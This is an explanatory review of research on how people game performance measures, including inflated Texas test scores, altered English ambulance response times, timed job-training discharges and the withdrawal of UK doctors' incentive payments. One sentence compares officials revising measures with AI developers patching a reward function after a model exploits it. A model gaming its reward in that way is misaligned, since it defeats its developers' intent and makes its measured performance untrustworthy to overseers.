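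Texas used its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to decide who graduated from high school and to evaluate teachers and principals. Scores rose so much that people called the gains the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth graders in 1994 with those in 1998. Reading scores on TAAS rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for other pupils, which was close to the national improvement.

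Fourth-grade mathematics was a partial exception. Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP over four years, clearly more than the country as a whole. Many of them probably did learn more, although their TAAS gains were still much larger.

The two tests also showed different racial gaps. On NAEP, the gap between white and black fourth graders in reading was about one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. The TAAS gap was around half that size and shrinking. Klein and colleagues suspected that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent the most time on TAAS drills, but they had no direct measure of this. They also noted that some pupils had reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would narrow the gap without any gaming.

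A small side study by Klein and colleagues points in the same direction. They gave about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools three other tests, in science and mathematics, a few weeks after TAAS. Individual pupils' scores on these tests had correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 with their TAAS scores. But when the researchers compared school averages, the correlation with TAAS mathematics fell to about zero, while the other tests' averages agreed closely with one another. This pattern would appear if schools differed greatly in how hard they drilled for TAAS, because drilling raises a school's average without changing how its pupils rank against each other. The evidence is only suggestive, since the 20 schools came from one part of the state and were not chosen to be representative.

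Neal reviewed the research on accountability and performance pay for teachers and found the same pattern in many studies as in Kentucky and Texas. Scores rise on the test that carries the stakes, while scores on other tests of the subject rise much more slowly or not at all.

### Waiting times and ambulances in the English health service

From 1996, English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of calls about a possible immediate threat to life within eight minutes. They largely ignored this target for several years, and in 2000 some managed only about 40 per cent. The government then started to give every organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) a public rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers of organisations with no stars risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a 2006 article by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher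 Hood, describes how reported performance jumped once the ambulance target counted towards the stars. By the end of 2003, even the worst services were close to 70 per cent.

Some of the reported improvement did not reflect faster responses. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In some services, calls bunched at eight minutes and dropped off sharply just after, much as altered exam marks bunch at a pass mark. Services also started the clock at different moments and classified very different shares of their calls as life-threatening.

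Corrections of this sort only help with near misses, so they may not explain the whole rise. If 10 per cent of a service's calls took between eight and nine minutes, moving all of them under eight minutes would add 10 points, but the worst services had improved by nearly 30. Counting fewer difficult calls as urgent could add more, so this calculation doesn't establish how much of the rise came from changes in recording.

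Scotland and Wales provide a better check because they had the same ambulance target but no star ratings. Bevan and Richard Hamblin reported in 2009 that only England met the target, and that the others missed it by wide margins. England's reported times may have been better than its real ones, but its ambulances were very likely arriving sooner too.

Hospitals responded similarly. The star ratings covered waiting times for operations, and long waits fell sharply in England while remaining common in Wales. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, where the government put less pressure on hospitals, and found that the English targets reduced waiting times without apparent harm to other aspects of care.

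Bevan and Hood list some harms that averages might hide. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, and some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were ready for the four hours to start. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and an estimated 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the teacher applies here too, because new appointments counted towards the target, follow-ups didn't, and both drew on the same doctors' time.

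These cases show that gaming occurred under high stakes, but they are less useful for measuring how much it grew, because Bevan and Hood had no comparable inspection of ambulance records from before the star ratings. Some manipulation in the NHS certainly predated the ratings. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that nine NHS trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more. Hospitals had been under political pressure to shorten their lists well before the ratings began.

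### Gaming that follows the calendar

Deadlines and exam dates allow a closer comparison, since the same staff can gain much from an action one week and little from it the next. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, for example, an American federal programme for poor and unemployed people, local agencies earned bonuses if enough of their trainees had jobs on the day they formally left the programme. The agencies chose that day and could delay it for up to 90 days after the training ended.

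Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied how agencies used this freedom in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004). An agency could discharge a trainee with a job at once, but it had reason to keep an unemployed one enrolled in case work turned up. At the end of the accounting year, an agency that was safely above its target could discharge its unemployed trainees, keep the bonus and start the new year with fewer likely failures. Courty and Marschke found that agencies did time their reports to increase their bonuses, and that this drew resources away from training and made the programme less effective.

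Schools have also used the timing of suspensions to game tests, since a weak pupil who is at home on exam day can't lower the school's average. David Figlio's *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006) examined 41,803 incidents in Florida schools for which two pupils were suspended. Comparing two pupils in the same incident removes most differences in how serious the offence was. Schools gave the pupil with lower test scores a longer suspension all year round, but the difference grew substantially around the exams, and only in grades that took the tests.

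*Food for Thought* (2005), by Figlio and Joshua Winicki, examined school lunches in Virginia. Districts with schools at risk of sanctions served substantially more calories on test days, while other districts didn't change their menus. The paper found some evidence that pass rates rose most where the lunches changed most. As with effort in Chicago, feeding children well may make their scores a more accurate measure of what they know, but a district that valued good meals for their own sake would serve them in other weeks too.

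Business sales follow the same rhythm. Salespeople and managers often have bonuses that depend on sales in the firm's financial year. Because firms end their financial years in different months, Paul Oyer was able to separate the effect of the bonus deadline from seasonal effects such as Christmas in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998). Manufacturers' sales tended to be higher at the end of their financial year and lower at the start of the next, and in many industries prices dipped at the year's end. Staff had probably hurried some of those sales along with a discount.

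In all four cases people did more of something when it was rewarded and less when it wasn't, which favours the cost-benefit explanation over habit. But the evidence doesn't generalize far. A heavy lunch in October can't raise a score in May, so serving one is useful only during the test period and has little chance to become a habit. Drilling old exam questions, which fills much of the school year, could more easily become habitual.

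### Stakes or lax security?

Richard Phelps, an American writer on testing, argues in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010) that researchers have blamed the wrong thing for a pattern in test scores discovered in the 1980s. John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, had noticed that his state's pupils kept scoring above the national average on a commercial test although the state did poorly on other measures. He asked other states for their results and found that elementary pupils in every state were above average. Lake Wobegon is a fictional town from American radio where "all the children are above average".

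Districts bought these tests and gave them without outside supervision. Staff could read the questions in advance, allow extra time, reuse the same version year after year and mark the papers themselves. Yet with one exception, in Texas, no law attached direct consequences to the scores. Phelps also found that inflation was worst in states that traditionally scored low, whether or not they had a separate high-stakes test. He concluded that lax security causes inflation whatever the stakes. In a later essay, *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, published in Nonpartisan Education Review, he calls score inflation real and common.

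Part of this disagreement is about the word "stakes". Koretz includes pressure that teachers feel without formal sanctions, as in the district where he first studied score inflation. Phelps replies that this definition makes almost any published test high-stakes, which leaves no low-stakes tests for comparison. He's right about that danger. A superintendent who wants good headlines does have something at stake, but if inflated scores are the only evidence of pressure, the theory that pressure inflates scores can't be tested.

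The Chicago case avoids this problem because formal consequences began there on a known date. Cheating then increased in weak classrooms but not in strong ones, which is hard to explain by poor security alone. Phelps's argument does explain cheating before 1996 well. In the 1980s, the district retested 23 schools it suspected of cheating and 17 others, and the suspected schools did much worse under supervision. Jacob and Levitt also thought that proper safeguards could greatly reduce cheating at fairly low cost.

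But locking up the exam papers wouldn't prevent coaching. Texas published its TAAS questions after every exam, and the next year's questions looked very similar. Koretz describes a New York standard on the use of percentages that was tested with 12 questions in five years, 11 of which followed one of two patterns. A teacher who drills students on those two patterns hasn't broken any rule, and stricter supervision on exam day wouldn't make the resulting scores more meaningful.

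Poor security and high stakes therefore both seem to matter. In the simple model where the amount of gaming is $g = s/c$, poor security makes gaming easier and so lowers $c$. Halving $c$ has the same effect as doubling the stakes $s$. Cannell's tests could show inflation with small stakes because cheating on them was so easy, and higher stakes could still increase gaming in Chicago.

### Is "spike" the right word?

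Test scores mostly did not spike, in the sense of a sudden, large rise followed by a fall. The table shows the excess gain per year, meaning how much more scores rose on the high-stakes test than on the audit test. The Chicago rows are upper estimates because they assume that the whole gain over prediction was excess. The last row comes from an earlier study of 26 states that Reardon and colleagues cite.

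| Place and subject | Years | Excess gain (standard deviations) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading | 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Chicago, mathematics | 4 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Chicago, reading | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading | 4 | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.045 to 0.085 |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Kentucky clearly stands out, even though a standard deviation doesn't mean quite the same thing on every test. But the effect of the stakes is also hardest to isolate there, because the test was brand new. Elsewhere the excess built up slowly, and in Chicago the effect on ITBS scores grew from 1997 to 2000. Jacob couldn't tell whether teachers were getting better at preparing pupils or whether later pupils had spent more years under the policy.

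Administrative tricks appeared much faster. Chicago's promotion rule applied only to grades three, six and eight, but schools could protect weak pupils by making them repeat an earlier grade first. Compared with 1993–95, the share of pupils repeating in 1997 was 33 per cent higher in first grade, twice as high in second grade, and two and a half to three times as high in grades four, five and seven. The share had begun to rise in 1996, perhaps because schools expected the rule. In most of these grades it peaked in 1997 and then fell somewhat, which is about the closest the Chicago records come to a true spike. Teachers and parents are very reluctant to hold the same child back twice, so after a year or two there were fewer candidates, and the fall doesn't mean that schools had lost interest.

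The difference in speed fits the idea that some tricks have to be discovered. Every school already knows how to make a pupil repeat a year, while coaching works best after a teacher has seen several versions of an exam and noticed which material recurs. The ambulance services also moved quickly, and they already knew how to alter a time in a log. This interpretation rests on a handful of cases, and none of the studies was designed to test it.

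Gaming didn't always increase as expected when stakes rose. Cheating didn't increase significantly in Chicago's stronger classrooms, the strongest schools didn't move more of their low-scoring sixth graders into special education, and manipulation of New York's Regents exams didn't vary with the stakes. Where gaming did increase, the use of administrative tricks rose suddenly and stayed high rather than falling back, while test scores rose gradually.

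## When the same measure is used for years, and when it is replaced

The score gains in Chicago and Texas built up while the testing programme stayed the same. When a state or district replaces its test, scores usually fall and then start to climb again. Researchers call this the sawtooth pattern because several such cycles on a graph look like the edge of a saw. Hoff (2000), writing in an American education newspaper, reported that scores on a new test start low, rise quickly for about two years, level off and then slowly decline. Koretz called the cycle "pretty much universal".

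In the typical case described in Newton's *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, a report for England's exam regulator Ofqual, a state gives one company's tests for several years, and each year's fifth graders rank higher against a national sample than the previous year's. When the state switches to another company's tests in the same subjects, the next fifth graders rank much lower. Robert Linn, an American testing expert, and two colleagues drew attention to this pattern in 1990.

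Part of this comes from how publishers rank pupils, not from teaching. They compare pupils with a sample who took the test when it was new, so if children across the country improve, every state looks better against the old sample. A new test with a recent sample removes that advantage. Linn (2001), in *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)*, lists three other reasons why scores rise on a test with stakes: districts reuse the same version for years, schools keep some pupils out of the exam, and teachers concentrate on the skills and question types it uses. A new test undoes the gains from reusing a version and from teaching to its content, but schools can still keep weak pupils out.

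The climb is less regular than Hoff's account suggests. A Center on Education Policy study, reported in Education Week (2009), examined 55 trends in the share of pupils rated proficient in 16 states. Only 15 levelled off, while 21 rose steadily and 19 zigzagged upwards. The largest gains didn't consistently come in the first years either. The tests stayed in place throughout these trends, so they don't show the drop when a new test arrives.

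### The district that took its old test again

A falling score on a new test could mean that the new test is harder. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, addressed this problem by giving the old test again to pupils in a district that had switched to a new one. The district was large, poor and urban, and its teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores, although they faced none of the formal sanctions that later became common.

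Third graders there took one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until the spring of 1986, and another, "Test B", from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one month of school.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
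|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | – | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The district's mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when it changed tests, then recovered fully, mostly between the first and second years. Third graders' official results in 1990 were about as good as those in 1986, but on the test used in 1986, the 1990 pupils were four months behind the earlier group.

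The two drops are about the same size after adjusting for the tests' different national samples. Test B's sample was seven years more recent, which made its scores a month or two lower. Without that effect, the 1987 drop was roughly four months, close to the four months the district had lost on Test C by 1990. After four years without Test C, the district did no better on it than it had on Test B when that test was new. Both scores were 3.7 when measured against the newer sample.

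The third graders of 1990 had never prepared for Test C, so forgetting can't explain their scores. Any test-specific skill the district had in 1986 belonged to its teachers and their materials, and by 1990 it was no longer reaching pupils. Teachers may still have known how to drill for Test C, but they had not kept doing it out of habit, or at least not enough to hold up the scores. The researchers gave Test C only once, so the drilling could have stopped in the first month or faded over four years. The result therefore doesn't favour either the cost-benefit explanation or the habit explanation.

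In reading, by contrast, the district lost eight months when it changed tests and had regained only one by 1990. With the newer sample, its reading scores on the two tests in 1990 were almost the same. Teachers seem to have found ways to raise reading scores on Test C but not on Test B, even though the pressure on them continued.

Pupils may not have tried hard on the retest because it didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave some classes a second version of Test B a few weeks after the real one, and the two sets of scores differed by no more than a month of schooling. The share of minority pupils hardly changed on average, so a change in the pupil population can't explain the result. The researchers also wrote their own test of the same content as Test B, with some open-ended questions. Because open-ended questions are harder for everyone, they first worked out which scores on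 the two tests were equivalent, using two other districts, one with low stakes and one with high stakes on a different test. Pupils in the study district still did seven months worse on the new test than on Test B in mathematics, and three months worse in reading.

Phelps complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the district and the tests are not named, so nobody can check the work. This is a real weakness, but secrecy was a condition of access. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

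### Getting used to a test

Some of the rise in scores after a test changes has causes other than gaming. Newton gives the example of a mathematics syllabus that drops calculus and adds statistics. In the first year, teachers have no past papers or tried lesson plans, and some may not know statistics well. Over the next few years they teach it better and pupils learn more of it. This gain is real, but it only brings statistics up to the standard that calculus had reached. Pupils also get used to the layout and the types of question, which lets them show what they already knew.

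Newton calls these two processes recovery and distinguishes them from augmentation, his term for coaching and reallocation. He expects recovery to begin in the second year and then tail off, and augmentation to come later because teachers need several papers before they can see a pattern. He doesn't measure this timing, but it gives a rough way to interpret a rising score. A jump in year two is weak evidence of gaming, while a rise that continues in year six is harder to explain by unfamiliarity.

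By this standard, much of the mathematics rebound in the American district looks like recovery, since most of it came in one year. The retest can't distinguish recovery from gaming, because pupils who were merely comfortable with Test B would also do worse on Test C. Either way, the published scores were misleading, because they compared the district with a national sample that had presumably not spent years getting used to the test.

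England's own results show the same kind of climb. Pupils first sat the GCSE, the exam taken at about 16, in 1988. The share with a grade C or better in English rose from 44 per cent that year to 58 per cent in 1994. In mathematics it rose from 37 per cent in 1988 to 47 per cent in 1993. Examiners at the time would have said that they were holding standards constant, which implies that pupils were learning much more, but Newton doubts that they were.

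English exam boards now try to keep the pattern out of the grades. If this year's pupils had similar earlier results to last year's, the boards set the grade boundaries so that a similar share get each grade, even if the marks on a new exam are lower. Otherwise pupils would get worse grades just because they were the first to take the new exam. In 2012 Ofqual extended the policy beyond the first year of a new exam to prevent grade inflation. Real improvements in teaching therefore no longer show up in the grades, and neither does gaming.

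### What there is to learn from old papers

A test can include only a small part of a subject. This does little harm if the part changes unpredictably, but Koretz reports that it often doesn't. He, Rebecca Holcombe and Jennifer Jennings compared New York's and Massachusetts's mathematics tests from 2006 to 2008 with each state's standards, the official list of what pupils should learn. Over the three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered 58 per cent of the standards and the Massachusetts test 90 per cent.

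New York's curriculum didn't show which standards mattered most, but past papers did. One algebra standard, on the angles formed when a line crosses parallel lines, came up six times in four years, while another, on representing numerical information in different ways, never came up. In English, about 12 per cent of the marks over five years went to interpreting characters, plot and setting, and about 2 per cent to judging whether the information and ideas in a text are accurate.

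Teachers can also learn how the test will ask about a standard. New York tested one standard on measuring mass with four questions in five years, three of them nearly identical. A pupil could get these right by matching the words "measure" and "mass" in the question with "scale" in the answer. Another standard asked pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as $3 \times 10^5$ and $7 \times 10^4$. Four of the five questions on it gave four numbers and asked for the largest. Koretz points out that a pupil can solve these by picking the one with the largest raised number, or, if there's a tie, the one with the larger number in front, which doesn't require knowing what an exponent is.

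These examples show that teachers could game the tests, but not that they did. Jennings and Jonathan Bearak supplied some evidence of that in 2014, when they found that scores improved more on the material that had carried the most weight in earlier years. Better teaching across the board wouldn't produce that pattern, but cynical drilling would, and so would teachers reallocating time in good faith to what the state seems to value most.

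The rules for predicting questions differ between exams. For an Ofqual study in 2020, about ten teachers in each of three subjects looked at four years of past papers and predicted what would come next. They often reasoned that a topic was due because it hadn't appeared for a while. In New York, it was safer to predict that last year's topic would come back. A teacher who moved from one system to the other would have to relearn how to predict the questions.

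Test developers have reasons to keep exams predictable. Reusing the design of an old question is cheaper than inventing a new one, parents and teachers protest when an exam surprises them, and similar questions make it easier to compare one year with the next. Linn wanted states that attach high stakes to tests to use a new test every year, equated to the earlier ones so that scores stayed comparable, though he admitted this would be expensive. Using a new test every year also conflicts with the usual way of equating tests, which, as Neal explained, depends on repeating some questions.

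### Whether a measure gets worse once it counts

E. F. Lindquist, who helped to create standardised testing in America, warned in 1951 that continued use of a test would weaken the correlation between its scores and what it was supposed to measure. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, the economists who studied job-training agencies, turned a similar idea into a test for gaming. In *A General Test of Gaming*, they compare how closely a measure tracks an organisation's true goal before and after the measure is tied to rewards. If the correlation falls, they infer that people are gaming the measure.

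For example, suppose the real benefit to trainees has a variance of 1 across agencies, and luck adds another 1 to the variance of the measure. The correlation between the measure and the real benefit is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Now suppose agencies start to earn bonuses based on the measure, and some game it more than others. If this gaming adds another 1 to the variance and is unrelated to the real benefit, the correlation drops to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. A researcher can look for this drop without observing any gaming directly.

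If every agency inflated its figures by the same amount, though, the correlation would stay at 0.71 and the test would not detect the gaming. A correlation can detect gaming that varies, and in the school district it varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, one of them by more than three years, while five others scored slightly higher on Test C.

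The published version, *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (2008), applied the method to a public-sector organisation and found evidence consistent with distortion. Few others could repeat this test, because it requires a record of the measure from before it was rewarded and a trustworthy estimate of the true goal. For American job training, estimating the true goal took a randomised experiment at 16 of more than 620 centres, which lasted seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million.

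Officials can't wait that long, so they choose a quick measure and revise it when it goes wrong. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) follows the US Department of Labor as it did this from the early 1980s. The department set a measure, local managers learned how to game it, the department noticed and changed it, and in some cases the managers adapted again. AI developers similarly patch a reward function after a model exploits it. Under the first employment measure, agencies could gain by choosing the day a trainee left. The department later checked employment about three months after that day instead, which made the choice of day much less useful.

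The managers had an advantage over the officials in Washington because they worked with the programme every day. Courty and Marschke conclude that officials can't foresee every response to a measure and should expect to keep revising it. They also note that the department was slow to find and correct the problems. When the department replaced a measure, it was trying to block particular tricks it had seen, whereas a state that switches to another company's school test may disrupt its teachers' tricks by accident.

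### Targets that rise with past scores

Sometimes the measure stays the same but the target moves. If this year's good result becomes next year's minimum, people have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman worked out how strong it is in a 1980 article, *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*.

Suppose a school earns a bonus of $b$ for each point above its target and pays the same amount for each point below. Each year the target moves by a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between the score and the old target. One extra point this year earns $b$ straight away, but it raises next year's target by $\lambda$, the following year's by $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on. These increases add up to one whole point, so the school eventually pays back the entire bonus. It gains only because the bonus comes first. If the school discounts future money at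 a rate $r$ per year, the extra point is worth

$$b \cdot \frac{r}{r+\lambda}.$$

With $r = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, that is one sixth of the advertised bonus. If the target equals last year's score ($\lambda = 1$), it is one eleventh.

The formula treats points gained through better teaching and points gained through tricks the same way, so a ratchet should discourage both. But it can also make it harder for a school that has already inflated its scores to stop. The higher target stays in place, and where missing it brings sanctions, the school may find stopping too risky.

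Hugh Macartney looked for the ratchet effect in North Carolina's schools in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (2016). The state based targets on pupils' earlier scores. A school that ends at fifth grade can raise its fifth graders' scores without facing the higher targets that follow, because those pupils move to another school, while a school that runs to eighth grade will face those targets itself. Macartney used this difference to separate holding back from other influences on scores. He found clear ratchet effects and attributed them mainly to teachers' effort.

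Officials can avoid the problem by basing targets on things the organisation doesn't control, so that doing well one year doesn't automatically raise the next year's target. In the job-training programme, the expected result for each centre depended partly on local unemployment and on the kinds of people it enrolled. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke evaluated these standards on the premise that the way officials set a target can change how staff behave.

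### Which strategies survive a new measure

Coaching and reallocation both raise scores on the old test, but their effects on a new test differ. Suppose pupils are meant to know algebra and geometry equally well, and start by knowing half of each. Teachers notice that algebra makes up 80 per cent of the test and spend more of their lessons on it. Pupils now know 70 per cent of the algebra and 40 per cent of the geometry. Coaching on familiar question types then raises their score on the old test's algebra questions further, to 80 per cent.

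| Test | Score before preparation | Score after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 80% algebra | 50 | 72 |
| New questions, still 80% algebra | 50 | 64 |
| New test, half algebra and half geometry | 50 | 55 |
| New test, 20% algebra | 50 | 46 |

The coaching stops helping as soon as the question types change, and scores fall by 8 points. The extra algebra still helps if the new test has the same emphasis. If the emphasis is reversed, pupils do worse than if nobody had prepared them, so part of a drop on a new test can come from lessons that pupils missed while preparing for the old one.

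Tricks that don't depend on the content of the test should still work after almost any change of test. A teacher can fix wrong answers on pupils' answer sheets in any multiple-choice exam, and a school can make weak pupils repeat a year whatever the next exam contains. Schools can concentrate on borderline pupils whenever there is a pass mark. Chicago's schools did this under two different exams, although they had to work out again which pupils were borderline when the pass mark changed.

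Question spotting carries over only in part. Teachers who have done it once know that it helps to collect past papers and look for patterns, but they have to find new patterns for the new test, which they can't do until a few papers exist. Their experience might make scores rise faster on a second test than on the first. The 1991 study can't confirm this because it has no record of the original rise on Test C. Its results on Test B are mixed, since mathematics scores mostly recovered within a year but reading scores had barely recovered after three.

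## When incentives are withdrawn

Replacing a test leaves teachers under pressure, whereas Britain ended many of its incentive payments to family doctors. In 2004 the National Health Service began to pay general practices, most of them small businesses owned by doctors, according to about 150 indicators of good care, such as the share of patients with diabetes who had a recent foot examination on record. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, at first supplied 20 to 25 per cent of practices' income. Payment depended on entries in patients' electronic records, which researchers could keep counting after the payments ended.

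### Twelve indicators that lost their payment

In 2014 the scheme dropped 40 indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracked 12 of them from 2010 to 2017, along with 6 that practices were still paid for. The data came from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded performance fell on all 12 within a year and changed little on the other 6.

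The falls varied widely in size. The share of patients with high blood pressure with lifestyle advice on record dropped by 62.3 percentage points. Thyroid tests for people with an underactive thyroid dropped by only 12.1 points, and cholesterol control in patients with heart disease by 10.7. Laboratory results are added to the patient's record automatically, while advice counts only if somebody at the practice records it.

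A missing entry for advice can mean several things. The table describes three invented practices, each with 100 patients who should get advice.

| Practice | Advice recorded, before | Advice given, before | Advice recorded, after | Advice given, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stops giving advice | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| B stops recording it | 90 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| C stops ticking the box falsely | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

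All three practices have the same records, which would show a fall of 60 points after the payment ends. Patients are worse off only at practice A. Practice B's staff kept truthful records before and have only stopped doing paperwork they are no longer paid for. Gaming fades only at practice C, where the record becomes more accurate.

An indicator that is recorded automatically removes most of this ambiguity. If fewer thyroid results reach the records, practices are ordering fewer tests, so Minchin and colleagues concluded that some of the care had really changed. The cholesterol figure is harder to interpret because the scheme counted patients with no recent result as having missed the target. Suppose a practice tests 95 per cent of its heart patients and 80 per cent of those tested meet the target, giving it a score of 76 per cent. If it then tests only 82 per cent, its score drops to about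 66 per cent, although nobody's cholesterol has changed.

Recorded lifestyle advice fell 50 points more than thyroid tests, which fell 12 points. Some of that difference may be lost care rather than paperwork or false entries, since a conversation about diet and exercise takes longer than ordering a blood test, and busy doctors may drop it sooner. Bruce Guthrie, who worked on the study, said in an interview, *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?* (2018), that the data could not easily separate changes in recording from changes in care. He suggested looking at what the advice was supposed to bring about. One of the dropped indicators paid practices for telling women about long-acting contraceptives, and prescriptions for these had risen when the payment began. If the recorded advice fell sharply but prescriptions held steady, patients probably lost little.

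This check would separate practice A from the other two, but not B from C. To identify gaming, researchers need a trace that honest work wouldn't leave. Blood pressure records offer one, because staff enter a number that is compared with a fixed target. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the readings that counted for payment were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year, and sat at the target. Honest effort is unlikely to be this precise, just as it is unlikely to make exam marks bunch at a pass mark. Like the calendar effects in job training and school suspensions, this pattern suggests that staff gamed the number mainly when it affected payment.

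### Scotland abolishes the scheme

Officials chose the 12 English indicators for removal, often because performance was already high or because they thought the indicator unimportant. Scotland abolished the whole scheme in April 2016 to cut bureaucracy, but kept collecting some of the data for three more years, while England kept paying. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 indicators, using data from 979 Scottish and 7,921 English practices. Relative to England, Scotland's recorded performance was significantly lower on 12 of the 16 indicators after one year and on 10 after three.

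The table gives five of the indicators. The changes are in percentage points, compared with England and with earlier trends.

| Indicator | How it enters the record | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −31.0 | −40.2 |
| Foot screening in diabetes | Staff tick a box | −13.8 | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure on target in patients with high blood pressure | Staff type in a reading | −10.5 | −13.7 |
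| Blood sugar below the loosest limit in diabetes | The laboratory sends a result | −3.2 | −5.0 |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | Mostly electronic prescriptions | −0.8 | −1.4 |

Entries fell further when staff had more freedom over them. Neither change in the last row is statistically significant. Morales and colleagues gave most weight to treatments and blood sugar, where recording habits matter least, and concluded that ending the payments probably harmed actual care slightly.

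The larger falls were in two indicators that were easy to game. A practice was paid for a mental health care plan if it ticked a box to say that the plan existed, without having to show that it was complete or any good. A doctor could record blood pressure as a number, which counted towards payment, or in free text, which a colleague could read but the payment software couldn't. But an honest doctor who no longer needs a reading to count may also write it in free text, which would lower the published totals just as an end to gaming would.

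Most of the decline came in the first year, which accounted for about three quarters of the three-year fall for care plans and about three fifths for foot screening. The cost-benefit explanation predicts a prompt fall, because ticking a box takes effort and now earns nothing. The slower decline afterwards could reflect a habit wearing off or practices gradually moving staff to other work. Annual totals can't distinguish between these possibilities or show how much of the early fall was a drop in gaming.

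Another form of gaming would not appear in the Scottish figures. Practices could exclude patients from the payment calculation as unsuitable, for example because they had refused treatment, and a practice that excluded its hardest cases would have earned more. Morales and colleagues included these patients, which gives a fairer picture of care but means the figures would show no change if practices had excluded patients to raise their pay and then stopped.

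### Falls larger than the original gains

Ho and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of the British scheme and found that recorded quality often fell below its starting level after payments ended. If payments had only added false entries on top of the usual care, ending them should have returned the records to that level. For the indicators with data on both the start and end of payment, the median gain three years after payment began was 1.4 percentage points, compared with what earlier trends predicted. Three years after payment ended, the median loss was 3.9 points.

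Across all 31 withdrawn indicators, the median loss was 10.7 points after one year and 12.8 after three. Most of these indicators come from the English and Scottish studies above, so the review doesn't independently confirm those studies' findings.

One interpretation is that payment weakened doctors' own motivation to do the work, and that this motivation did not recover. Psychologists have found this effect in other settings, and parents at a group of Israeli day-care centres kept arriving late after a fine for lateness was lifted. Doran, Maurer and Ryan (2017), in *Impact of Provider Incentives on Quality and Value of Health Care*, describe incentives as potentially "highly addictive" for this reason. Alternatively, the calculation may underestimate what the scheme achieved. Many indicators were already improving before 2004, and the calculation assumes that they would have kept improving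 at the same speed without payment. If they would have slowed down anyway, as scores near 100 per cent must, the scheme achieved more than 1.4 points and the loss is less surprising.

A screening programme for problem drinking, which also paid English practices, is harder to explain this way. According to Morales and colleagues, an earlier study found no benefit when payment began in 2008, but screening fell rapidly to below the 2008 level when payment ended in 2015. Doctors may have come to see screening as a paid extra. They may also have taken the end of payment as a sign of official priorities and decided that screening wasn't worth doing.

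Researchers also disagree about how much of the original gain was false. To explain why incentive schemes improve recorded processes but rarely patients' health, Doran and colleagues suggested that some doctors "misreport their way to high achievement". Deaths from the conditions covered by the British scheme did not fall faster than in comparable countries. However, Ho and colleagues cite a national study in which hospital admissions for these conditions fell by about 8 per cent relative to other admissions within three years. Other policies may have contributed to that fall, but false entries in medical records would not have reduced admissions.

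### Practices that carried on

An earlier British study seems to contradict this. Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2014), in *Withdrawing performance indicators*, used the records of 644 practices to examine eight indicators for which payment ended in 2006 or 2011, and found that performance hardly changed. After the 2011 removals, practices still measured the blood pressure of 92 to 94 per cent of the relevant patients. The largest significant shortfall on any of the eight indicators was 1.2 percentage points, for cholesterol tests in heart disease.

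For seven of the eight, some payment remained. The scheme stopped paying practices to measure blood pressure but still paid them to control it, and a patient without a reading counted as a failure, so practices had to keep measuring to earn that money. The amount didn't seem to matter much. For patients on lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, the most an average practice could earn from testing and control together fell from £1,018 to £255 a year, and the standard for full payment became stricter. Testing still rose from 91.1 to 92.5 per cent over the next six years. Once a practice has a system for calling patients in, a small payment may be enough to keep it running. Similarly, a teacher who already knows a trick needs less reason to use it.

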